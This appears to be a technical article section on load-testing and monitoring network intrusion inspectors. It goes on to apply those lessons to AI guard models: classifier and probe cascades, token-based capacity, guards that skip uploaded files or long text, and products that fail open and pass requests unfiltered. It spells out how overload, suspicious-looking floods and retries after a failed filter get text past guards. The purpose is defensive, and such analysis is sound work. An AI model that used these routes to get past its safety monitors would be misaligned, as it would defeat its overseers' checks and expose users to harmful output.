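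An update can also make both inspectors fail at once. On Cisco's older Firepower 7000 and 8000 series, operators deploy configuration changes to both members of a pair at the same time, and the deployment either succeeds or fails for both, according to Cisco. This keeps their settings consistent, but a change can install successfully and still make Snort crash on traffic that arrives an hour later. Where the product allows it, an operator can update one inspector and let it handle real traffic for a day before updating the other.

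Even a standby from a different maker doesn't help against a flood that exceeds the capacity of both inspectors, so the operator still has to decide whether the link should go into bypass or disconnect when the last inspector fails.

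## Testing the inspector under load and watching it in service

An inspector may not handle overload, crashes and power cuts the way its settings suggest. The operator can deliberately cause each failure to find out before an attacker does. This takes an isolated test network with a machine that sends traffic, a target that receives it, and an inspector with the same software version, rules and failure settings as the one in service.

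While background traffic runs, the tester sends known attacks and harmless requests and records three results separately. The first is whether the inspector detected each attack, and how long the alert took. The second is whether the attacks and harmless requests reached the target, according to the target's own records. Traffic always passes a passive inspector, so in that case the tester checks whether the inspector received its copies of the traffic. The third is whether the operator learned that inspection was incomplete, and a log entry that nobody reads doesn't count.

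A throughput test measures only the harmless traffic that passes. Suppose a tester sends 4 gigabits per second of harmless traffic and 100 attacks through each of three inline devices:

| What the device does | Harmless traffic delivered | Attacks detected | Attacks that reached the target | Alarm | Throughput test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects everything | 4 Gbps | 100 | 0 | Not needed | Pass |
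| Has stopped inspecting and passes everything | 4 Gbps | 0 | 100 | None | Pass |
| Inspects what it can and drops the rest | 3 Gbps | 75 | 0 | Yes | Fail |

In a test that measures only throughput, a device that inspects nothing passes, and the only device that fails is one that let no attack through. Forwarding takes less work than inspection, so a device that has silently failed open, and now forwards traffic without inspecting it, may even get the best score.

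### Known attacks at rest and under rising load

The tester first runs the traffic generator without the inspector, to check that neither the generator nor the switch is slow enough to distort the results. *Benchmarking Methodology for Network Security Device Performance* (Balarajah, Rossenhoevel and Monkman, 2023), usually called RFC 9411, requires this check. It is the Internet Engineering Task Force's method for measuring inline firewalls and intrusion prevention systems.

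With the inspector connected and no other traffic, the tester first sends each attack several times. Any miss here has a cause other than overload, and the tester should fix that cause before going on. The attacks should differ in how easily overload hides them. A good set includes one that fits in a single packet, one that needs many packets, one sent in fragments (as in the 1998 tests), and one that comes late in a long connection.

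The tester then raises the background traffic in steps, for example to 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, 100% and 120% of capacity, and repeats the attacks at random moments during each step. RFC 9411 recommends holding a load for at least 300 seconds. Shorter steps can miss a slight overload. If the inspector in the earlier queue example received 1.01 million packets per second, 1% more than it can handle, its buffer would take 200 seconds to fill, so a one-minute step would show no losses.

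Balarajah and colleagues also require the load to rise slowly enough not to overwhelm the device. An attacker won't raise it slowly, so the tester should add a run in which traffic jumps from 10% to 120% at once. After each overload, the tester returns to a light load and repeats the attacks, some of them on connections that were open during the overload.

### Other traffic and costly inputs

Capacity depends heavily on the traffic. NSS Labs' *Enterprise Firewall Comparative Test Report* (2025) gives the following figures for three of the seven firewalls it covers, in megabits per second:

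| Traffic | Juniper SRX4300 | Fortinet FortiGate-200G | Forcepoint 2210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDP, 1,518-byte packets | 80,000 | 20,000 | 10,715 |
| UDP, 64-byte packets | 11,496 | 10,620 | 1,804 |
| Encrypted web traffic, 113.8 KB responses | 3,423 | 2,320 | 2,631 |
| Encrypted web traffic, 0.2 KB responses | 158 | 147 | 102 |

The Juniper firewall carried about 500 times as much traffic in the easiest of these tests as in the hardest. The UDP packets held dummy data, and NSS Labs doesn't present them as realistic. In the last row, most of the work presumably goes into setting up encryption for each connection, since the firewall handled 5,055 connections per second with tiny responses and 3,423 with large ones. A load of "75%" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states the traffic mix.

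The tester should vary the traffic mix, the packet size and the number of connections one at a time, then combine the worst value of each. To test the connection table, the tester can send half an attack, leave that connection idle while others fill the table, and then send the rest. An inspector that has discarded the connection's record will miss the attack.

The next inputs should come from the inspector's maker. When developers fix a flaw that makes an input slow to inspect, they usually keep that input as a regression test to check that later versions don't bring the flaw back. The operator can ask for these inputs, or ask the maker to run them and share the results. The tester sends them at light load, together with the known attacks, and compares their inspection time with that of ordinary input of the same size.

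Products that handle a heavy load can still fail on unusual input. In 2011, three of six firewalls crashed during an NSS Labs test and stopped passing traffic, according to Network Computing's *Three Firewalls Flunk Stability Tests, NSS Labs Reports*. All six had passed two other stability tests. Fortinet supplied a patch, but its firewall crashed again in later testing and needed a manual restart.

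### Stopping the process, reloading the rules and cutting the power

The tester now causes failures at a moderate load and compares each result with the policy chosen for that failure. It is worth both ending the inspection process and freezing it so that it stays in memory without doing any work, because some monitoring programs only check that the process exists and would miss the freeze. To test a rule reload, the tester should keep some connections open and send attacks on them before, during and after the reload.

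To simulate a power cut, the tester should pull the plug instead of shutting the device down, because an orderly shutdown may give the software time to switch on the bypass itself. If the device has two power supplies, both must be unplugged. Cutting the power also tests the alarm.

The tester should time the recovery by sending a harmless request and a known attack every second, on both old and new connections. Suppose a bypass restores the link four seconds after a power cut, and the inspector resumes work after six minutes but ignores connections that are already open. Recovery then takes four seconds for users and six minutes for the inspection of new connections, but an old connection that stays open for another three hours goes uninspected the whole time. The tester should also record the second interruption to the link, when the bypass ends.

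### What RFC 9411 requires

RFC 9411 covers only inline devices, so it doesn't apply to a passive IDS. It requires testers to turn fail-open off and logging on, and to use the same configuration for every benchmark. With fail-open off, a device shouldn't be able to raise its score by letting traffic skip inspection. An operator who turns fail-open on in service is running a configuration the benchmark didn't test. So is an operator who uses features based on machine learning or behavioural analysis, which testers should switch off under the RFC.

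The main throughput test in Balarajah and colleagues' method requires that fewer than one in 100,000 transactions fail and that the device unexpectedly reset fewer than one in 100,000 connections. Neither limit covers missed attacks. They define throughput as traffic that the device has examined and allowed, but the test equipment can measure only what comes out, whether or not the device examined it. They recommend checking beforehand that the device detects attacks, and a tester who skips this check must explain the implications in the report.

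An appendix describes how to test detection under load. The attacks should cover at least 500 serious vulnerabilities from the past ten years, and the recommended rate is ten attacks per second. The background traffic is 45% of the device's maximum for unencrypted web traffic plus 45% of its maximum for encrypted web traffic, so the device runs at about 90% of capacity if the two loads add up. The device has to report every attack it detects. The tester reports how many attacks the device blocked, how many it didn't block, and how much the background traffic degraded.

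The RFC 9411 test is much better than measuring throughput alone, but it doesn't reach overload and it uses ordinary web requests. The RFC leaves out fragmented traffic because it has become uncommon, although an attacker can still send it. Its security section acknowledges that fragments and other unusual traffic could slow a device enough for a denial-of-service attack, but offers no test for this.

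### What public test results disclose

NSS Labs tested whether seven firewalls kept blocking attacks at minimal, 50% and 75% load, and ran further tests above their maximum load. To pass, a firewall had to raise an alert for each attack and never let forbidden traffic through, even by failing open. All seven passed. This is good evidence against silent failure, but the report gives neither the number of attacks at each load nor the traffic mix on which the load percentages are based.

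Three of the seven firewalls, from Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, failed evasion tests in the same report. They could still pass the load tests, which only required them to keep blocking the attacks they had blocked without load.

Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks then released new software, and within three weeks both products moved from the lowest rating to the highest, according to *CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs Announce Follow-On Enterprise Firewall Results* (2025). A test result therefore applies only to the software version tested, and a later update could also make the result worse.

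Vendors' announcements give less detail. The firewall maker SonicWall reports that its product blocked every attack "under heavy traffic loads" in a 2025 RFC 9411 test for the industry group NetSecOPEN. The announcement doesn't give the load or the fail-open setting. If the laboratory followed the RFC's appendix, fail-open was off and the load was about 90%.

A buyer should ask for detection results with and without background traffic because, as Security Magazine points out, products easily detect attacks that arrive with no other traffic. An older CyberRatings report on a Forcepoint product, *Cloud Network Firewall (CNFW)* (2022), gives a separate result for tests without background traffic, in which the product blocked 977 of 977 exploits. The buyer should also check which tests a certificate covers. EANTC, a German laboratory, lists only performance tests for NetSecOPEN and offers resilience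 to denial of service under load as an additional test.

### What 300 trials without a miss prove

If an inspector misses a share *p* of attacks, the chance that it detects all of *n* independent attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of detecting 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A tester who sees no misses in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

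Security MEA's *SonicWall Named a Leader and Fast Mover for Enterprise Firewalls* reports that SonicWall's firewall blocked the 1,380 publicly known exploits, which by this rule gives a limit of about 0.2%. The other group, of 180 private exploits, gives a looser limit of 1.7%. Both limits assume that the exploits are a random sample of the attacks the firewall will face, which is doubtful for any fixed list.

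A clean result proves much less if the tester repeated the test until it came out clean. If the true miss rate is 1%, ten attempts of 300 trials each have about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean result. The tester should therefore count every attempt. One miss in 300 trials raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

Trials close together may not be independent. Suppose an inspector misses everything for one minute in every ten, a miss rate of 10%. A five-minute test of 300 attacks that starts at a random time has a 40% chance of falling entirely between two of these gaps, in which case every attack raises an alert. Spreading the trials over many runs, at random times, greatly reduces the risk that they all fall between gaps.

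Trials measure the miss rate only under the load the tester used. In the Nimda experiment described earlier, Snort detected all 300 attacks with ordinary background traffic, but none once the traffic also included slow-to-process packets every three seconds. The first result correctly put the miss rate below 1% for ordinary traffic. But an adversary who chooses the load can raise it to as much as 100%, and more trials with ordinary traffic wouldn't reveal this.

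### Alarms to set in service

A laboratory test can't cover every kind of traffic an inspector will receive, so the operator also needs alarms. The thresholds below are starting points to adjust after a few weeks of normal traffic.

| What to watch | When to raise the alarm | What this alarm can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Packet loss | Loss exceeds 0.4% over a few seconds | Losses at the switch |
| Buffer | It is more than half full | Losses at the switch or network card |
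| Memory | The inspector reaches a limit | A shortage of processor time |
| Operating state | The inspector restarts, fails open or goes into bypass | A fault that leaves the state unchanged |
| Known attack sent every five minutes | No alert arrives | Most gaps much shorter than five minutes |
| Alerts per million packets | The rate falls well below normal for that hour | Short gaps, and losses hidden by decoy alerts |

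The packet loss threshold comes from Leblond's file-extraction test and applies to the change between two readings, not to the total since startup. The memory alarm can also use Suricata's count of how often it enters "emergency mode", which it does when its connection table runs out of memory.

Sending a test attack at regular intervals checks the whole path from the cable to the operator's screen. The attack should go to a machine set aside for the purpose, and a separate machine should check that the alert arrives. If the inspector loses traffic for 50 seconds, a test attack sent every five minutes has only a 17% chance of falling in that gap, so this test can't replace the drop counters.

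A drop in alerts may mean fewer attacks, but it can also mean that the inspector is missing traffic. At the California Institute of Technology, a drop was the first sign of a saturated copy port.

Operators should compare the number of alerts with the amount of traffic. The sample statistics in Suricata's documentation show 14,721 alerts in 450 million packets, or about 33 per million. If traffic triples and the number of alerts stays the same, the rate falls to 11 per million, which is worth investigating even though the daily total seems normal. A rule update that removes a noisy signature also lowers the rate, so the operator should check recent changes first. Counting each type of alert separately also helps, because a flood of decoys can keep the total high while other alerts disappear.

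Traffic growth can overload an inspector without a fault or attack. The nidsconf tool that Dreger and colleagues wrote for Bro can estimate when a machine will become too slow for its settings if traffic grows at a given rate. The operator can then repeat the load test before that date and after each software update.

### Marking the gaps and going back over them

An hour without alerts looks the same in the records whether the inspector was working or not. The operator should therefore log every period of incomplete inspection, with its start and end, the cause, the traffic affected, the estimated loss, and whether a recording exists. Reports should mark these periods "not inspected" rather than "no attacks".

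The marked period runs from the last clean reading before the losses to the first clean reading after them. If the counters update every eight seconds and show new losses at 10:00:08, the gap may have begun just after 10:00:00. Connections that were open during the gap should stay marked until they close, because the inspector may be unable to follow them afterwards.

If a recording exists, the operator can run it through another copy of the inspector, which does not have to keep up with live traffic. That copy should run in isolation, with any available fix for the cause, since the recording may contain the input that stopped the original. The replay should start well before the gap, because the traffic that caused the overload may have arrived several seconds before the first loss.

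Without a recording, the operator has to look for the effects of an attack. The logs of the protected machines may show unusual requests, new accounts or changed files, and firewall logs may show connections to unfamiliar addresses. The operator should check machines that hold valuable data or lack security updates first. The search should continue past the end of the gap, because an intruder who got in during those 50 seconds may do nothing noticeable for days.

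High processor use with little traffic suggests that some inputs take a lot of processing to inspect, and someone may have sent them deliberately. A regular peak more likely comes from something like a backup that runs at the same hour every night. An attacker who knows the backup schedule can use that peak too, so the gap in inspection isn't safe to ignore even when its cause is harmless. Once the operator has found the cause, they should add the traffic that triggered the overload to the test set for the next software version.

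## Applying the lessons to AI guard models

A guard model screens the text that goes into or comes out of another AI model, for example to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. The main model is usually a large language model, which reads and writes text as tokens (words or parts of words). An input guard reads the user's request, and an output guard reads the answer, either before the user receives it or as it appears on the screen. A guard that holds text back until it has finished reading is an inline inspector. One that reads the text as it is sent is closer to a passive inspector, although it can still cut the answer short.

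### What guards cost in computing and delay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first guard system of this kind in 2025. The system used separate classifiers for the input and the output, which together added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, according to *Exstill* (2026), a survey of how AI laboratories screen their traffic. Anthropic's paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), calculated the overhead from the average input and output token counts in 1,000 exchanges from real traffic.

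A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs:

| Design | Computing the guard needs (first design = 100) |
|---|---|
| One classifier reads the request, another reads the answer | 100 |
| One classifier reads the request and the answer together | 150 |
| A small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% to a larger one | 27.8 |
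| A probe reads everything and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier | 3.5 |

A probe applies a simple formula to the main model's activations, the numbers that the model calculates as it processes each token. Because the model calculates these anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For a main model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

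If the first design also added 23% in this comparison, the last one would add about 0.8%. That fits Anthropic's estimate, reported in *Exstill*, of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

Other laboratories also use a check that needs little computing to select what a more demanding one examines. This arrangement, called a cascade, goes back at least to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Google DeepMind runs probes on its Gemini models to detect people using them for cyberattacks, and OpenAI uses small classifiers to select what its slower Safety Reasoner assesses. But OpenAI also monitors its Astra model for misalignment whenever outside customers have it use tools, and says that this takes significant computing.

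Guards also add delay. The guard in *ADTGuard* (2026) adds about 2.3 milliseconds per output token to a model with 8 billion parameters, or 2.4 seconds for an answer of 1,024 tokens. A guard that works in parallel with the main model can add much less, provided it keeps up. In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), every guard tested took less time per decision, on average, than the main model took per token, even with the faster of two main models. These measurements come from steady operation, though, and a guard that keeps up on average can still fall behind when many long requests arrive at once.

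Anthropic's figures also describe ordinary traffic. The 5.5% comes from a month-long shadow run that began in December 2025, in which the guard read real exchanges without acting on them. People also spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final design, but they were asked to get past the classifiers' judgement, not to overload the classifiers.

### Reading the same text as the main model

The insertion and evasion problem applies almost unchanged to AI guard models. A guard has to receive the same input as the main model, and some products don't do this by default.

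According to the October 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the filter for Azure OpenAI (Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models) checked the latest user message for harmful content. It could also check documents for hidden instructions, but only if the customer had tagged the text as a document. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a similar gap in Model Armor, Google's guard service. When it protects Gemini through that integration, it doesn't screen PDFs or other uploaded files, so the customer has to send them to Model Armor separately. If someone uploads a 30-page PDF with a one-line question, the guard may therefore check only the question, even though the model uses the whole PDF to answer it. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which describes a gateway between applications and models, says that its guard checks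 only the input unless the operator changes a setting.

These are evasions in the 1998 paper's sense, because the main model accepts text that the guard never read. In an insertion, the guard would instead judge a request partly by text that the main model never received. This could happen if a service shortened a long conversation to fit the main model after the guard had read all of it.

A length limit has the same effect as inspecting only the start of each connection. If a guard reads at most 8,000 tokens, 84% of a 50,000-token request goes unread. Model Armor accepts files of up to 4 megabytes. LiteLLM, a gateway that can call Model Armor, blocks larger files by default instead of forwarding them unread.

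A guard model can also misclassify an answer it has examined in full because it hasn't seen the request. Anthropic found this weakness in its first design and replaced the pair of classifiers with one that reads both sides of the exchange. Serious failures in testing fell from about 19 to 9 per million attempts, but with only 13 failures before the change and 2 after, the true improvement could be quite different. The new classifier needed 50% more computing. Network inspectors face the same trade-off, since reading traffic more accurately uses more capacity.

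A probe avoids most of this problem because it works on the main model's own activations, so it covers exactly the tokens that the main model has processed. The network equivalent is software on the protected host that reports what the host received. Only whoever runs the main model can install a probe, so a company that buys access to someone else's model usually can't. A probe may also misclassify text even when it covers all of it.

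### Counting capacity in tokens

Suppose a group of guards can process 2 million tokens per second. Normally 1,200 requests arrive per second with 1,000 tokens each, which takes 1.2 million tokens per second, or 60% of capacity. Then another 20 requests per second start to arrive, each with 50,000 tokens. The number of requests has risen by only 1.7%, so a chart of requests per second would barely change, but demand has risen to 2.2 million tokens per second, 10% more than the guards can handle.

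The backlog now grows by 200,000 tokens per second. If the service waits at most half a second for the guards, new requests start to miss that deadline after five seconds, when the backlog reaches a million tokens. Most requests that time out will be ordinary, because ordinary requests outnumber the long ones by 60 to 1.

Quotas have to count tokens for the same reason. Suppose each account may send 60 requests per minute. At 50,000 tokens per request, one account can send 50,000 tokens per second, so 16 accounts can use up the guards' spare capacity of 800,000 tokens per second. If the quota is 60,000 tokens per minute instead, using up the spare capacity takes 800 accounts, and someone who sends 60 ordinary requests per minute notices no difference. People with long documents, however, can send only one per minute unless the service gives them a larger quota.

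The guards may also have to read the answer, and its length isn't known in advance. A quota can reserve tokens for the longest answer the caller has allowed, then return the unused ones.

An output guard's workload also depends on how often it runs. Suppose the main model writes 1,000 tokens in reply to a 10,000-token request, and a guard checks the exchange after every 50 tokens. If it starts from the beginning each time, its 20 checks cover 210,500 tokens, although the exchange contains only 11,000. Cunningham and colleagues avoid most of this repetition by caching, or storing the work already done on earlier text. On Amazon's cloud, the default interval is 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). A 4,000-character answer therefore takes 80 calls to the guard, compared with 8 at an interval of 500. Kong warns that the guard may react later when intervals are longer.

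Guards are easier to plan for than network inspectors in one respect, because a simple classifier does about the same amount of work on any two texts of the same length, while packets of the same size can take very different amounts. Anthropic's 2025 input classifier writes one token after reading the text, and its output classifier writes none. A guard that writes out its reasoning before deciding is less predictable, because the length of that reasoning varies. The work per token also rises somewhat with the length of the text, so counting tokens slightly understates the work that long requests take.

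The 20 long requests therefore have little leverage, because each of their tokens displaces about one token of other people's text. They are an ordinary flood that looks small only when measured by the number of requests.

### Suspicious text costs more in a cascade

A cascade of guards gives attackers their leverage back, because it sends text that merely looks suspicious on to a classifier that needs more compute. Snort's quick first check is open to the same kind of attack.

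In Anthropic's shadow run, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The larger classifier therefore clears nearly all the text it examines. If an attacker could make all traffic look suspicious to the probe, the larger classifier would have 18 times its usual work. That increase is far smaller than Snort's slowdown, but it could easily overload a classifier whose operator had planned for ordinary traffic.

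Suppose 1,200 requests arrive per second, and 66 of them go to the larger classifier, which can handle 132 per second. Another 66 suspicious-looking requests per second would fill it, although they add only 5.5% to the traffic. These requests don't have to be harmful or get past the guard.

The probe design uses the least computing on ordinary traffic but has the widest gap between its usual and worst cases. In the cascade that starts with a small classifier, that classifier processes every exchange and uses a third as much computing per exchange as the larger one, so passing on all traffic instead of 10% would only triple the total. The probe design still needs less computing in the worst case, so an operator could buy enough capacity to cover it. If suspicious exchanges are no longer than others, this would take about 64% of the computing that the first design needed.

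*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a finer-grained version of the same idea, in which a probe calculates additional terms only while its result remains uncertain. This method was often as accurate as the full calculation, with only slightly more computation than the simplest probe. Borderline inputs need the most computation, so capacity planned from average uncertainty would run short if many of them arrived together.

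When the larger classifier is at capacity, the service can make requests wait, refuse them, or rely on the probe alone. The last option is a form of load shedding, and it gives the weakest check to the text that looked most suspicious.

### When the filter fails or finishes late

Cloud providers have made different choices about what happens when a guard can't do its job:

| Product | If the guard fails | Other documented behaviour |
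|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | The request goes through unfiltered | The same happens if the filter doesn't finish in time |
| Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | The request goes through unscreened | The same happens where Model Armor isn't available in the region |
| Google's Discovery Engine | The service rejects the request by default | The customer can choose to let requests through |
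| LiteLLM | The gateway rejects the request by default | The customer can choose to let requests through |

The last three products can all use Model Armor, but what happens when Model Armor fails depends on the product that calls it, so an operator can't tell just from knowing which guard is used. The Discovery Engine default comes from Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, last updated in June 2026.

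In documentation from November 2025, Microsoft explains that an unfiltered answer arrives with HTTP status 200, the ordinary code for success. The only sign is an error object in the response with the message "The contents are not filtered". An application that checks only the status code will treat the answer as screened. The 2024 edition described this behaviour in the same words.

Google's platform rejects some requests it can't screen and lets others through, and the rules are easy to get wrong. If a request reaches a region that lacks the customer's Model Armor template (the file that holds its settings), the request fails with an error. If the region lacks Model Armor altogether, the request goes through unscreened. In blocking mode, the platform reports quota and permission problems but skips screening when Model Armor has an internal error. Customers can also turn on screening for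 a whole project, but it only inspects, without blocking, until someone changes the initial mode.

Both Microsoft and Google have chosen to keep the service running when a filter fails, which is safe only if harmful requests are no more likely to arrive during a failure than at other times. That may not hold if a filter can finish too late, because long or suspicious-looking requests might slow it down. Microsoft doesn't give the time limit, and neither company documents how often requests go through unscreened or whether anyone has caused this on purpose.

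A failed guard may be easier for an attacker to exploit than a failed passive monitor, because the monitor sends no reply, while the model's answer shows at once whether the request got through. If it didn't, the attacker can try again. On Azure, the response even reports when filtering didn't run. Application developers need that report but have no reason to pass it on to users.

An application that needs screening should treat a missing screening result as a failure and withhold the answer. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that a normal answer with no sign of blocking doesn't prove that screening took place, and advises testers to log skipped checks separately. Testers can apply the earlier procedure here by disconnecting or overloading the guard in a test environment, then sending a request that it should block.

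### What accounts and waiting change

Unlike a passive monitor, which can't slow the traffic down, a service can make callers wait. If the 10% overload in the token example lasts ten minutes, the backlog reaches 120 million tokens, and the last request waits a minute for the guards. The guards still read everything, whereas a passive monitor under the same overload would leave about 9% of the traffic unread once its buffer was full.

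Storing the backlog is easy too. At about four bytes per token, 120 million tokens take roughly half a gigabyte, far less than the stored packets in the earlier network example. The limit is usually how long callers will wait. People leave, programs time out, and many programs then resend the request, which adds to the load. Beyond a certain wait, it is better to refuse new requests immediately and tell callers when to try again.

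Giving each account an equal share of the guard models' time is a much better defence than giving each network address an equal share of a detection system's time, because creating an account usually takes more effort than forging an address, particularly if the service checks a payment card. It doesn't stop someone with hundreds of accounts or stolen access keys, and it does little on a free service that doesn't ask users to sign in.

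Callers may also have to pay for the guard's work. Microsoft charges for evaluating a prompt even if the filter blocks it, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. An attacker who sends more text therefore pays more, unless they use a stolen key, in which case its owner pays. The price stays the same during an overload, whereas it rises in the scheme by Chakraborty and colleagues.

A network monitor tends to run out of capacity before the machines it protects, but this isn't generally true of guard models. A guard usually does far less work per token than the main model, so if the operator has sized both for the same traffic, a flood of long requests may overload the main model first. But a flood of requests that an input guard refuses loads only the guard, because those requests never reach the main model. Limiting refused tokens per account would help.

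### Guards that share servers

A provider can save money by letting many customers share one group of guards, but one customer's ordinary traffic can then delay another's. The 20 long requests in the token example might come from a law firm that has started to upload contracts, and the requests that time out might belong to a school. With separate quotas or queues for each customer, only the law firm's requests would wait.

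Guards that look separate may also depend on the same service. UiPath's *May 2026* (2026) announces guardrails for AI agents built with the company's software. One detects harmful content and another detects leaks of intellectual property, but both run on Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, as does the built-in filter for Azure OpenAI. A customer who uses both guardrails with an Azure OpenAI model may count three layers of protection, but all three could stop at once if that service failed.

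An update can also slow down many applications at once. Google lets customers set Model Armor to a version called Stable, which it planned to switch to version 3 by 25 September 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Every template with that setting upgrades automatically, so if a new version were slower on long documents, they would all slow down. A customer can instead specify the new version for one application first and watch it under real traffic. Customers can't stay on versions 1 or 2 indefinitely, because Google retires both on 29 November.

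These risks are inferred from how the services fit together. None of these announcements reports a joint failure, so how often one happens is unknown.

A probe runs on the main model's server by design, so if the server fails, the probe and the answers both stop. This part of the system therefore fails closed without having to be configured that way. A larger classifier behind the probe can still fail on its own.

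### Holding the answer or screening it after release

A service can hold an answer until a guard has checked it, or release it before the check finishes. The delay from holding depends on how the service divides the text for checking. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for this delay and an average case in which an answer has 160 tokens in 16 sentences and each check takes 36 milliseconds. If the main model generates 50 tokens per second, the answer takes 3.2 seconds without a guard. The table shows the delay that each method adds, and what happens if an overload makes the guard ten times slower.

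| When the guard checks | Added delay at 36 ms per check | Added delay at 360 ms per check |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after the whole answer | 0.04 seconds | 0.36 seconds |
| After each sentence, while the main model waits | 0.58 seconds | 5.76 seconds |
| After each sentence, while the main model writes the next | 0.04 seconds | 2.76 seconds |

Checking the whole answer once adds little to the total time, but the user sees nothing for more than three seconds. Checking each sentence while the main model writes the next also adds little delay, as long as the guard takes less time per sentence than the main model's 200 milliseconds. A check could slow down from 36 to 199 milliseconds and still add less than a fifth of a second to the answer. Above 200 milliseconds, every sentence adds to the delay. As with a capture buffer that is filling up, the problem is hard for users to notice until the guard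 is already too slow, so the operator should monitor the time per check rather than wait for complaints.

Microsoft and Amazon both hold text by default and offer early release as an option. In Microsoft's asynchronous mode, the user receives text as soon as the main model writes it. If the filter finds a violation, it signals within about 1,000 characters and stops the answer. At roughly four characters per token and 50 tokens per second, the user could have been reading the unscreened text for five seconds by then. Microsoft advises applications to remove text that the filter flags late, and recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. In November 2023, Microsoft restricted asynchronous filtering to approved customers because some harmful text might reach users, but the mode is now open to all customers.

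Amazon's version blocks the rest of an answer once its guard finds a problem, but in this mode it can't mask sensitive information such as names, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

If a service holds answers until the guard has checked them, an overload makes them late, and users complain. If it releases them before the check is finished, they arrive at the usual speed while the guard falls further behind, so nobody outside the service has any reason to notice. Microsoft's asynchronous mode lets the application measure this gap by reporting `check_offset`, the position up to which the filter has finished checking. In one of Microsoft's examples, the filter stops an answer containing song lyrics when it has cleared the text only up to character 65, and the section under review runs to character 1,056. An application can compare `check_offset` with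 the amount of text it has received, and pause the display if the difference grows too large.

Removing a model's output afterwards works only if the output was just text. An agent's output can also be a command that deletes a file or sends an email, and flagging the command after it has run can't undo it. OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner asynchronously to keep delays low. That is reasonable for conversation, but for an agent it would be safer to release text early and hold each command until the guard has checked it. At 36 milliseconds per check, this would delay an agent that issues 100 commands by 3.6 seconds.
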